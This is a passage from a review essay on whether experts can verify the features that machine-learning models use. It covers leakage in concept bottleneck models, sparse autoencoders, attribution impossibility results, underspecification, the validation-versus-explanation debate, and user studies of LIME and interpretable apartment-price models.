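| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Recorded concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did almost as well with one concept as with ten, whichever concept it was, so it must have been encoding the grade itself in that concept's value. The models trained by the other two methods did about as well as the recorded concept values allow, so they leaked much less information about the grade in this way.

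Margeloiu and colleagues also produced heat maps for the bird concepts. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the legs, even in the independent model. Heat maps are weak evidence, as the tests with planted flaws showed, and the team acknowledges that they may not suit this purpose. But the labels also give a reason to expect this result, because Koh and colleagues had given all birds of a species the same concept labels. A network could therefore learn a bird's leg colour by recognising the species from any part of its body.

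Separate training doesn't always prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to estimate whether a handwritten digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5, using data that contained no 4s or 5s. The correct answer to both questions was always no, so the concepts should have been useless for telling odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network, which received only the two probabilities, classified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities still varied slightly with the shape of the digit, and the second network learned to use that variation.

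Another experiment tested what happens when an important concept is missing. The outcome was positive if at least two of three independent properties were present, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. Someone who knows those two properties can be certain of the outcome if both are present or both absent, and otherwise has to guess, which gives an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores contained information about the missing property, enough to predict it with an AUC of about 0.75.

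Leakage also undermines corrections, because replacing a predicted value of 0.98 with a plain "yes" deletes the hidden information. Havasi and colleagues found that joint and sequential models often got worse as an expert corrected more concepts, and still made mistakes when they had all the correct values. But Koh's knee models improved with corrections, so the damage varies with the data and training.

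Skirzyński and colleagues found especially severe leakage in robot classifiers whose concept labels came from an image-and-text network instead of people. The basic bottleneck classified 71.9% of the robots correctly, but only 53.6% when every concept was set to its true value. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount when they instead rounded the model's own concept scores to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change the model's answers about the concepts, so the drop must come from removing extra information in the scores. Anyone with access to the model can run this rounding test without new concept labels.

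Researchers have also proposed numerical measures of leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares how well a simple classifier predicts the outcome from the estimated concepts and from the true ones, and treats any advantage for the estimates as leakage. It gives the example of a model that recognised men partly by storing the name of a basketball team in the score for "young". This measure needs correct concept labels. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure based on information theory, but tests it mainly on artificial data.

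### Remedies for leakage and their costs

The most direct remedy is to give $f$ only yes-or-no values, called hard concepts. If the network gives a bone spur a probability of 0.9, the model makes one prediction with a spur and one without, and averages them with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. With many concepts, it draws random lists of yes-or-no values and averages the resulting predictions.

This creates a problem when concepts depend on each other. Suppose an animal is equally likely to have fur or scales, but never both. If the model draws the two answers separately, a quarter of its lists describe an animal with both and another quarter an animal with neither. Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts one after another, so that each answer can depend on the earlier ones. On the bird photographs, the versions compared as follows:

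| Model | All concepts right | Species right | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, $\lambda=0.1$ | 47.9% | 82.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Joint, $\lambda=0.01$ | 0.1% | 82.1% | 0.9 hours |
| Hard concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% | 2.1 hours |
| Hard concepts, predicted in turn | 81.4% | 81.7% | 4.6 hours |

The times are approximate because they are the reported time per pass through the data multiplied by the number of passes. The model in the second row almost never got the whole list of concepts right but still identified most birds, which is a clear case of leakage. The model that predicted hard concepts one after another was one percentage point less accurate than the best joint model and took about five times as long to train.

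Hard concepts don't rule out leakage either. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 kinds of case, whatever the concepts are named. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless hard concepts captured more about the digit images than one would expect. Forcing the concept scores to be uncorrelated also failed to prevent leakage, because uncorrelated scores can still contain information about each other. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues report that they can remove leaked information from soft scores with Monte-Carlo dropout, which averages predictions made with random parts of the network switched off.

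*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes between sufficient and minimal concept scores. A score is sufficient if it keeps all the information about its concept, and minimal if it contains no other information. The usual loss rewards only sufficiency, so it does not penalize a score that tracks bone spurs accurately but also encodes the hospital.

If the list of concepts is incomplete, stopping leakage reduces accuracy. Havasi and colleagues deal with this by adding a side channel, a set of unnamed yes-or-no features that the network learns for itself. Information missing from the named concepts can then go through the side channel instead of distorting the scores. They estimate how much the concepts cover with a completeness score

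$$C=\frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}$$

where $I(y;c)$ measures how much the concepts $c$ reveal about the outcome $y$, and $I(y;c,x)$ how much the concepts and the image reveal together. If $C$ is 1, the image adds nothing. If $C$ is 0.6, 40% of the available information about the outcome is outside the named concepts, and an expert who approves the list has approved only part of what the model can use. The model can also predict without the side channel, at lower accuracy.

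*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues against trying to remove all leakage, because real lists of concepts are rarely complete, which makes strict bottlenecks impractical. That position is reasonable for someone who mainly wants accurate predictions and some insight into them. But an expert who has to confirm which features a model uses is better off with a side channel whose contribution they can measure than with extra information hidden in the value of a named medical concept.

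Even without leakage, the expert needs to know how the network estimates each concept. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ties each concept to a place in a medical image, so that a doctor can check whether the evidence for it is where it should be. The paper reports accuracy comparable to standard bottlenecks. Such a check would reveal that a network was using the hospital tag to detect "bone spur", but not that it was using the brightness of the bone.

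Developers can also avoid collecting concept labels by training a bottleneck to imitate an existing opaque network. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes one such method, in which an automated agent names the concepts. The paper acknowledges that if the opaque network relies on a shortcut, a faithful copy may reproduce the shortcut without exposing it. It recommends that people review the concept names before anyone uses the model for important decisions.

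### Networks that compare an image with examples

Some visual features are easier to point at than to name. A prototype network stores small patches from its training images and compares them with the patches of a new image. Its explanation has the form "this part of the image looks like that part of a known case". In the standard version, each patch becomes a list of numbers, and the similarity between a patch and a prototype is

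$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two lists and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The similarity is high when $d$ is close to zero and falls towards zero as $d$ grows. For each prototype, the network keeps the highest similarity anywhere in the image, and a weighted sum of these values gives the prediction.

Rudin's group adapted the design to mammograms. Their network first classifies the edge of a mass, for instance as smooth or spiky, and uses that classification to estimate the risk of cancer. Radiologists marked the regions that mattered in some of the training images, and the training penalised prototypes that responded elsewhere. This makes it harder for a prototype to rely on a tag in the corner, but it takes some of the radiologists' time.

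The weak point is the claim that two patches look alike. The network measures distance between its own lists of numbers, and two patches can be close by that measure without looking alike to a person. Compressing an image can change the similarities even when people can hardly see the difference. When two patches do look alike, the network may be matching their colour while the radiologist assumes it is matching their outline. Markings limit which regions the network uses but don't determine which property it compares there. To find out, someone has to alter the colour or the outline separately and check whether the similarity changes.

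### Sparse autoencoders: naming features after training

A concept bottleneck needs its names before training. A sparse autoencoder reverses the order by splitting the activity of a trained network into many features, which people then try to name. Let $h$ be the activity of one layer. The autoencoder computes feature strengths $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Mh+b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and rebuilds the layer's activity as $\hat h=M^\top z$. Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to minimise

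$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_j z_j$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Suppose $h=(4,3)$. The autoencoder could rebuild it from the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with strengths 4 and 3, or from the single direction $(0.8,0.6)$ with strength 5. Both are exact, but the penalty is $7\alpha$ for the pair and $5\alpha$ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature if this combination is common. Researchers hope that such features match ideas that people recognise.

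If experts can recognise what a model's features represent, they can remove the wrong ones. In a test of a method called SHIFT, researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier relied partly on gender. People then looked at the texts that activated each relevant feature, judged which features concerned gender, and switched those off. The classifier became much less dependent on gender and better at recognising the professions in balanced data. Unlike most of the repairs for image models, SHIFT didn't require training examples that broke the link between the shortcut and the label. However, the autoencoder used to extract the features had to isolate gender in ones that people could recognise.

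*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) applies the idea to tables. It trains an ordinary neural network, fits a sparse autoencoder to the last hidden layer, and retrains the network's final step to work from the autoencoder's reconstruction. The autoencoder's decoder and the final step both compute weighted sums, so they can be merged into one step with weights $W'=WM^\top$, where $W$ contains the final step's weights and $M^\top$ the decoder's. The prediction is then a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features.

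The average F1 scores over the seven datasets are 0.81 for XNNTab, 0.81 for the ordinary neural network, 0.83 for boosted trees, 0.76 for decision trees and 0.58 for logistic regression. XNNTab therefore performs almost as well as the network it is built from. The comparison leaves out explainable boosting machines, which are much stronger than a single tree, so it doesn't show whether XNNTab is more accurate than the best models that experts can already read.

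The names of the features are less reliable than the scores. To name each feature, a program takes the training cases that activate it most and searches for a short rule that describes them. In a model that predicts income, the rule for one feature is "female, aged 18 or under, working at most 24 hours a week". It covers 236 of the 978 cases that strongly activate the feature, or 24%. An expert who approves or rejects this feature by its name knows little about the other 742 cases. Coverage ranges from 24% to 82% among the rules that Elhadri and colleagues list for this model.

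The model also uses some features for which the program finds no rule. This matters most to someone looking for a shortcut, which could be in an unnamed feature or in the unexplained part of a named one. Several features have almost the same rule, such as a capital gain above 14,682, 15,022 or 19,266 dollars, so removing one of them may change little. The average number of active features to check per prediction ranges from three for spam to 115 for types of forest. Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable, but acknowledge that the rules are post-hoc and not always complete. Experts can read the weighted sum, but they still need to test whether the names correctly explain its terms.

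### Features extracted by language models

Clinical notes contain facts that hospital tables often lack, such as whether a patient lives alone. A language model can read each note, answer a fixed list of questions and put the answers in a table. A points score or an additive model then predicts from the table. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that such systems are concept bottlenecks, with the questions as the concepts. A doctor can compare each answer with the sentence it came from, which is a practical advantage over image bottlenecks.

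The new risk is that the answers are wrong. If a note mentions that a patient's father had diabetes, the language model may record diabetes for the patient. The additive model would then show a readable effect for a column called "diabetes", but that column would partly record whether the note mentions diabetes. Errors also become more likely as the number of questions grows. If each answer independently has probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the chance of at least one error among $m$ answers is $1-(1-\epsilon)^m$. With 30 questions and an error rate of 2%, 45% of patients would have at least one wrong answer, although many of these errors wouldn't change the prediction.

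Average accuracy can hide the errors that matter. In the robot experiment, a language model and the simulated expert each got about 80% of the concepts right, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections and the language model's achieved 11%. The language model's errors were concentrated on knees, which needed correcting most often. A hospital should therefore have clinicians answer the same questions as the language model for a sample of notes, and compare the answers question by question, separately for patients with and without the outcome and for each hospital that supplied notes. If the language model finds "lives alone" more reliably in one hospital's notes because they follow a template, the "lives alone" column will partly identify the hospital, even though the column's name and curve look reasonable.

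## Proofs and arguments: what a check can and cannot establish

If a hospital suspects that its "lives alone" column partly identifies where a note came from, testing the model on more patients helps only if some of them have a living situation that differs from what the source of their note would predict. Oh and Jin (2026) explain why in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, using the example of a chest X-ray model that may rely on how patients are positioned instead of on signs of disease.

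Their argument can be written as a short proof. Let $a(x)$ be 1 if X-ray $x$ shows signs of disease and 0 if not, and let $b(x)$ be 1 if the patient is lying down and 0 if standing. Suppose that every sick patient in the available data shows signs of disease and is lying down, and that every healthy patient shows none and is standing.

1. Both features match the diagnosis in every available case, so $a(x)=b(x)$ in every available case.
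2. One model predicts $h(a(x))$ and another predicts $h(b(x))$, where $h$ is the same rule. The two models give every available patient the same prediction.
3. Accuracy, AUC and all other test scores depend only on the predictions and on recorded facts about the patients. The models therefore get the same score on every test and in every subgroup.
4. No test score on these data can reveal which of the two features a model uses.

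The two models make the same predictions only if their features match each other, though neither feature has to match the diagnosis perfectly. If each feature is right for 90% of patients but they are wrong for different patients, the models will make different predictions, and a test can distinguish them.

Adding data from another hospital reveals a model's reliance on posture only if posture and disease don't always go together there, because the model then does worse. Otherwise, the new data are as uninformative as the old. A single sick patient who was standing up would be enough to show whether the model relies on posture, but the data include no such patient.

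In practice, two features rarely agree for every patient, but the exceptions can be too few to notice. If the features differ in one patient in 1,000, a test on 500 patients has a 61% chance of including no such patient. A test needs about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of including at least one, and one patient hardly changes an AUC. Someone has to search for these patients and score the model on them separately.

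The proof applies only to test scores, not to other ways of examining a model. If both features are columns in a table, anyone can read an interpretable model to see which one it uses. With an opaque model, a researcher can alter one feature and see whether the prediction changes.

### Equally accurate models that later diverge

Training has the same limitation as testing, because it also compares models by their errors on the available data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind. Which model it returns depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed. These models all belong to the Rashomon set, and the paper examines how they behave when conditions change.

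One of its examples is a standard model of an epidemic with two parameters, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. At the start of an epidemic, infections grow at the rate

$$\beta-\frac{1}{D}$$

so early case counts reveal only this difference. For example, $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$ and $\beta=0.7$ with $D=2$ both give growth of 0.2 per day. But the first pair predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%. Both parameters have a plain meaning, so making the model more interpretable wouldn't help. A forecaster needs outside evidence, such as a study of how long patients stay infectious.

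D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in larger models by training them repeatedly with different seeds. Fifty copies of an image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease had similar AUCs on images from familiar camera types. Their AUCs varied more on images from a new camera type, and the smaller number of those images doesn't fully explain the difference.

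The example closest to checking features is a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Most patients have a routine blood test in the morning, and doctors order extra tests at other times for patients they are worried about. The time of a test is therefore a clue to the diagnosis, but it depends on how a hospital organises its wards. The team trained 15 networks on the same records, then shifted the recorded times in the test data and removed blood tests that weren't needed for the diagnosis. The networks' scores fell and varied more from one network to another. In two networks that differed only in their random seed, the changes reversed different numbers of decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times.

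Readable models can be underspecified too. Polygenic risk scores predict a trait from a weighted sum of genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so researchers sort them into clusters and use one variant from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, choosing different variants from the same clusters. The scores were about equally accurate for British people, but their accuracy varied far more for people of other backgrounds. Accuracy in the first group was only weakly related to accuracy in the second (a rank correlation of 0.135). Reading every weight in all 1,000 scores would not show which ones would work for the second group.

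Correcting the model in the asthma problem should somewhat reduce its accuracy on the old data, but when training is underspecified, removing a feature does not necessarily reduce accuracy. A kidney model trained without the time of day did as well on ordinary test data as the original, although D'Amour and colleagues describe this result as preliminary.

An expert's approval covers only the trained network they examined. If a hospital retrains the network with the same program and data, the new one may rely on different features, so the expert has to check that one too.

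### What a feature's credit can reveal

Since test scores can't identify the features, a natural next step is to compute how much credit each feature deserves. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on two of the most popular methods, Shapley values and integrated gradients. Both have two properties:

- They are complete, meaning that the credits add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a set of baseline cases.
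- They are linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate curves, each feature gets the credit it would get if its curve were the whole model.

Suppose someone uses the credits to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds to a feature near a particular case, such as "the score rises" and "the score falls". Let specificity be the chance of a correct answer when the first description is true, and sensitivity the chance when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

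$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

Someone who ignored the credits and tossed a coin would get a sum of exactly 1.

The theorem applies only if the feature varies continuously and the baseline includes values outside the range in question. The model must also come from a class flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple bends elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

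A small example shows why the theorem holds. Take models that use only body temperature, a baseline patient at 37 °C and a new patient at 39 °C:

| Model | Score at 37 °C | Score at 38 °C | Score at 39 °C | Score at 40 °C | Credit for temperature at 39 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Temperature gets the same credit in models A and B, but a slightly higher fever raises the score in A and lowers it in B. In model C temperature gets no credit, even though the score changes by one point per degree around 39 °C. The credits correctly measure the difference from the baseline patient. They are misleading only if read as predicting how the score would change if this patient's temperature changed a little.

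This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on real models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used each method to judge whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image tests covered single pixels, which matter little to a radiologist, so they are weaker evidence about larger features such as hospital tags.

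Several checks remain possible. The usual methods describe a linear model correctly, and the gradient is reliable for very small changes. Experts can also answer the question from an additive model's whole curve, but not from a Shapley value, which gives only the curve's height at one point.

For anything else, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the outputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ times the feature, and someone wants to know whether changes of up to $\delta$ can move it by $\varepsilon$. With $n$ random tries there are no false alarms, and the chance of detecting such an effect is at least

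$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five tries give a chance of 92%. For ten pixels that may act together, exceeding 90% takes about 20,000 tries. This is feasible on a computer, but the number of tries grows exponentially with the number of features, so someone must first choose a few features to test.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete. If two columns are nearly interchangeable, one good model may rely more on the first and another more on the second, so a faithful ranking has to change between them. As a compromise, the paper proposes averaging each feature's credit over many models, which makes the credits stable but no longer separates features within a correlated group. Like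 an explanation that is true to the data, such an average doesn't show a hospital which of the two columns its own model relies on.

### Must an explanation sometimes be wrong?

Rudin objects more generally to explaining opaque models. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it disagrees with the model 10% of the time and users can't tell when, they can't trust it.

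This is convincing for surrogates, which are meant to stand in for the whole model, but narrower statements about an opaque model can be entirely true. For example, "Removing the hospital tag changed the diagnosis in 180 of these 200 images" can be true even though it leaves out almost everything else about the network. An expert who wants to know about the tag may need nothing more.

The main problem is that a hospital can't tell whether the model and its surrogate use the same features when they agree. The 90% figure matters less, because the hospital can run both on each patient and see when they disagree. Rudin also makes this point about features, and the proof about posture supports it, because two models can give identical predictions from different features. Even 100% agreement on the available patients wouldn't show that the explanation named the features the model uses.

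Rudin's example is a dispute over COMPAS, the score used in US courts. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Suppose the score drops steeply with age among young people and then levels off. A straight line misses part of that pattern, and a term for race can absorb some of the remainder if racial groups differ in age. The linear model would then describe a trend in the scores correctly but misrepresent how COMPAS computes them.

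### Whether a good record is enough

Some philosophers and doctors think the search for explanations is mostly unnecessary. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that careful validation can justify using a system that nobody understands, even if it cannot show how its advice follows from causal knowledge of the field. Medicine has precedents, since doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

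The experts' judgment may also be unreliable. London's *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* points out that professionals routinely overestimate their ability at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods that often outperform them. A doctor who rejects an unfamiliar feature may therefore be wrong.

Durán and Jongsma defend a similar position in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite them for the view that information about a system's reliability can justify a doctor in accepting or overriding its output. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) also favour thorough validation and distrust explanations of single cases. According to Hatherley and colleagues, one of their reasons is that an explanation of how a model reached an answer doesn't show that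 the answer is right.

A defender of validation has a good reply to the proof about posture. Relying on posture does no harm if posture and disease agree wherever the hospital will use the model. This reply fails when the agreement ends, for example because the hospital buys a scanner that lets sick patients stand. It also fails when using a model changes the outcome, as it would if a hospital sent asthmatics home based on a model's prediction.

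The comparison with aspirin therefore supports a stricter kind of validation than a high AUC. Drug trials compare patients who get the drug with patients who don't, so the equivalent for a model is a trial that compares the patients of doctors who use it with the patients of doctors who don't. Such a trial could detect the harm to asthmatics without anyone understanding the model, but only after some had been harmed. Reading the asthma term beforehand doesn't require anyone to be harmed. A model's trial result can also go out of date when a hospital changes its equipment or routines, whereas aspirin stays chemically the same.

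Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, respond to the charge that putting interpretability before accuracy could be a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one, which gives designers a reason to build the interpretable one. This is a good argument about which systems doctors will use, but doctors' preferences aren't evidence that a system uses the right features. Blackman, reviewing arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

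Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring defend post-hoc explanations while accepting that they only approximate the model. Human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, yet people rely on them. Explanations can help users predict how a model's output will change with its input, which Hatherley and colleagues count as a degree of causal understanding. They cite a study in which radiologists with heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than radiologists who saw only the model's output.

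These benefits are real, but they don't show that an expert can use the explanations to check features. Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations may fail to reveal a shortcut, as they did in the tests with planted flaws. A heat map can help a radiologist reject a wrong answer but still not reveal that the model used a hospital tag to reach a correct one. An explanation that lets someone predict how the output will respond to a change in the input is faithful in the respect that matters here, so this benefit depends on the faithfulness that critics say is missing.

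Hatherley and colleagues themselves give an example that shows why the real reason matters. A manager rejects a proposal and cites the budget, but is worried about losing influence. The budget may be a good reason to reject it, but finding more money won't change the manager's mind. Likewise, if the explanation for a model's prediction is a patient's fever but the model relies on something else, a normal temperature won't change the prediction.

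### From the model to the world

Oh and Jin argue that successful validation and a faithful explanation don't show that a feature belongs to the phenomenon being predicted. Validation compares the model's outputs with real outcomes, and a faithfulness check compares the explanation with the model. Neither compares the inside of the model with the process that produces the outcomes. Oh and Jin give the example of the COVID-19 networks, whose heat maps marked text on the X-rays the same way they marked cloudy patches in the lungs. Telling the two apart required knowledge of radiology and of where the images came from.

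They then consider an extreme case, a model that matches the phenomenon on every possible input. Two such models can compute the same outputs through different internal steps. A scientist who has one of them and a perfectly faithful explanation of its steps can't tell from the model's reliability and the explanation's faithfulness whether those steps match the ones in nature. If they do match, the scientist's belief about nature is true by luck.

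Oh and Jin argue that if a researcher allows only models that follow known causes, the explanation repeats the causes the researcher built into the model. If an engineer designs a network to estimate bone spurs first and arthritis second, its structure is not evidence that arthritis works that way. The network may also estimate bone spurs by steps unlike anything that happens in a knee.

How much this matters depends on what the model is for. Durán, in later work that Oh and Jin discuss, holds that reliable tracking is enough to justify belief in a model's output, and Oh and Jin agree where the goal is prediction. A hospital would have little reason to worry about a model that gave the right answer for every possible input, including altered images. That extreme case is still a problem for a biologist who wants to publish a mechanism. The posture case is a problem for both the hospital and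 the biologist, because the agreement holds only in the available data.

Faithful explanations can still suggest hypotheses, and Oh and Jin accept this use if there is outside evidence to test the hypotheses against. The colon cancer network suggested one such hypothesis, which pathologists then tested against patients' survival.

The same reasoning applies to interpretable models. A model that people can read is in effect its own perfectly faithful explanation, so reading it establishes which features the model relies on but doesn't answer the other questions. The asthma term was easy to read, but doctors had to explain where it came from. The meaning of a readable feature can also change. A model may use temperature sensibly to predict sepsis, but if a ward starts giving every patient a drug that lowers fever, a normal temperature will no longer mean what it did in the training data, even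 though the model's temperature curve will look the same.

### Evidence that can separate the features

Changing the temperature in a patient's record shows whether the model relies on it, but not whether temperature itself affects survival. One way to test that is to give patients a drug that lowers fever. A model can be right to use a feature for prediction even if the feature doesn't affect the outcome, but doctors who plan to act on the feature also need evidence that it does.

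The other way to separate two features is to find data in which one varies without the other. Oh and Jin suggest a ward that X-rays every patient in the same position. Suppose it has ten sick and ten healthy patients, all lying down. A model that relies only on posture gives all twenty the same answer and gets exactly ten right. A model that recognises the disease with 90% accuracy gets about eighteen right. We learn more about the model's use of posture from these twenty patients than from any number of patients for whom the two features agree. A real model may use both features and score somewhere in between. The ward may also have a different scanner, so a lower score doesn't prove that posture was the cause.

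Choosing the ward or deciding which part of an image to edit takes prior knowledge, which can be wrong. The designers of the transport model, for example, found that the data contradicted one of their assumptions.

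## Experiments and surveys: whether people notice wrong features

Subject knowledge helps only if the expert notices that something is wrong with the model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, tested this with a deliberately bad classifier. It was trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

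The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of which were right. The classifier misidentified a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which marked the patches behind each prediction, and answered the questions again.

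| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

That is a large change, but no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students may have noticed the snow only because they had a second look. Unlike the 200-person study of planted shortcuts, this one didn't include a good classifier, so we can't tell whether explanations would have made students trust that less too. Snow is also easy to recognise, unlike a change in tint or the style of a hospital's scanner.

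*LIMEtree* (2020) gives a reason to doubt LIME's explanations. LIME often hides a patch of an image by filling it with its average colour, but a patch of snow filled this way still looks like snow. Hiding it may barely change the prediction, so LIME can misjudge how much the snow matters. When patches were blacked out instead, a network still gave a husky picture a 59% probability of "Siberian husky" with only one segment visible. This wasn't the classifier the students judged, since it also recognises chihuahuas and Eskimo dogs. The students' classifier did rely on the background, as its predictions on the 60 photographs showed, but an engineer who had only LIME's output would have weaker evidence of this.

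Ribeiro and colleagues also tested members of the public, using two classifiers that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. The first was trained on newsgroup posts full of clues such as authors' names and email headers, and the second on the same posts with many of those clues removed. The first scored 94.0% on held-out posts but 57.3% on religious websites, while the second scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the websites. Participants saw up to six texts with the words that had mattered most to each classifier, and chose the classifier they expected to work better in the real world. They were good at picking the second, even though the first scored higher on held-out posts.

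In another test, people marked words that the bad classifier shouldn't use, and the team retrained it without them. Three rounds took each person just under 11 minutes, and the resulting classifiers did much better on the websites. Participants removed about 200 words on average, and 174 words were removed by at least half of the participants. They needed no training in machine learning because each feature was a word, and most people can tell that an author's name has no lasting connection to atheism.

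### Inspecting a model and judging a case

All of these participants were asked about a model, whereas a doctor who receives a prediction on a ward is usually asked about a patient.

Before a hospital adopts a model, doctors can check whether its features are right with no patient waiting. They can compare curves, look up odd records, ask colleagues and come back the next day. Each correction applies to every later patient. The physicians who edited curves in GAM Changer worked this way.

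On the ward, a doctor has to accept or reject one prediction about one patient, perhaps within a minute. The doctor needs to know whether that prediction is right, which doesn't depend only on the features the model uses. A network that relies on a hospital tag can still be right about a particular patient, and using only sensible features doesn't prevent a model from being wrong about someone with an unusual combination of symptoms. The prediction may also influence the doctor before they have formed their own view.

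Judging individual cases is also a slow way to discover a wrong feature. Suppose a feature makes the prediction wrong for one patient in 100. A doctor who sees 60 predictions has a 55% chance of seeing no such patient, and may not recognise the problem if they do see one.

Experts may be able to check a model even if people in an experiment fail to correct its single predictions. Success at inspection also doesn't show that doctors will catch errors at the bedside.

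### Members of the public and apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments on case-by-case use with 3,800 members of the public. In one of them, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments, most with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone who had a model saw the same predicted price. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or all eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. People were randomly assigned to one of these four versions or to a group with no model, with about 250 people in each group.

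Participants practiced on ten apartments with their actual prices, then worked through twelve more. For each one they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were much too high.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow it significantly more closely on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were. On the two unusual apartments, people who could see a model's weights were less likely to correct its mistake than people who couldn't.

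This is surprising, because the weights can help people spot the mistake. If a model adds $300,000 for every bathroom, it will price a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $600,000 above the same apartment with one, and anyone who thinks about that will doubt the prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that participants were too focused on the weights to notice how odd the apartment was.

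Their other experiments support this. The results were much the same when the team scaled the prices down to the US median. When participants had to estimate the price before they saw the model, those who could see its weights corrected its mistakes better than similar participants in the earlier experiments. And when a note flagged an apartment as unusual, the disadvantage of visible weights nearly disappeared.

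People who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices. This result comes from an analysis the team hadn't planned, so it is weaker evidence, but it suggests that a long list of weights can do more harm than a short one.

However, the experiments provide little evidence about whether people notice wrong features. Floor area and number of bathrooms do affect the price of an apartment. The model failed because a straight line fits unusual apartments badly, and no participant had to decide whether a feature belonged in the model. The results are a reason for caution about showing a model's workings next to each prediction, but we can't tell from them whether the same people could have found a bad feature if asked to look for one.

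### Data scientists and misread graphs

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, asked people to inspect a model that predicts from 1994 US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then planted or raised those problems in the model.

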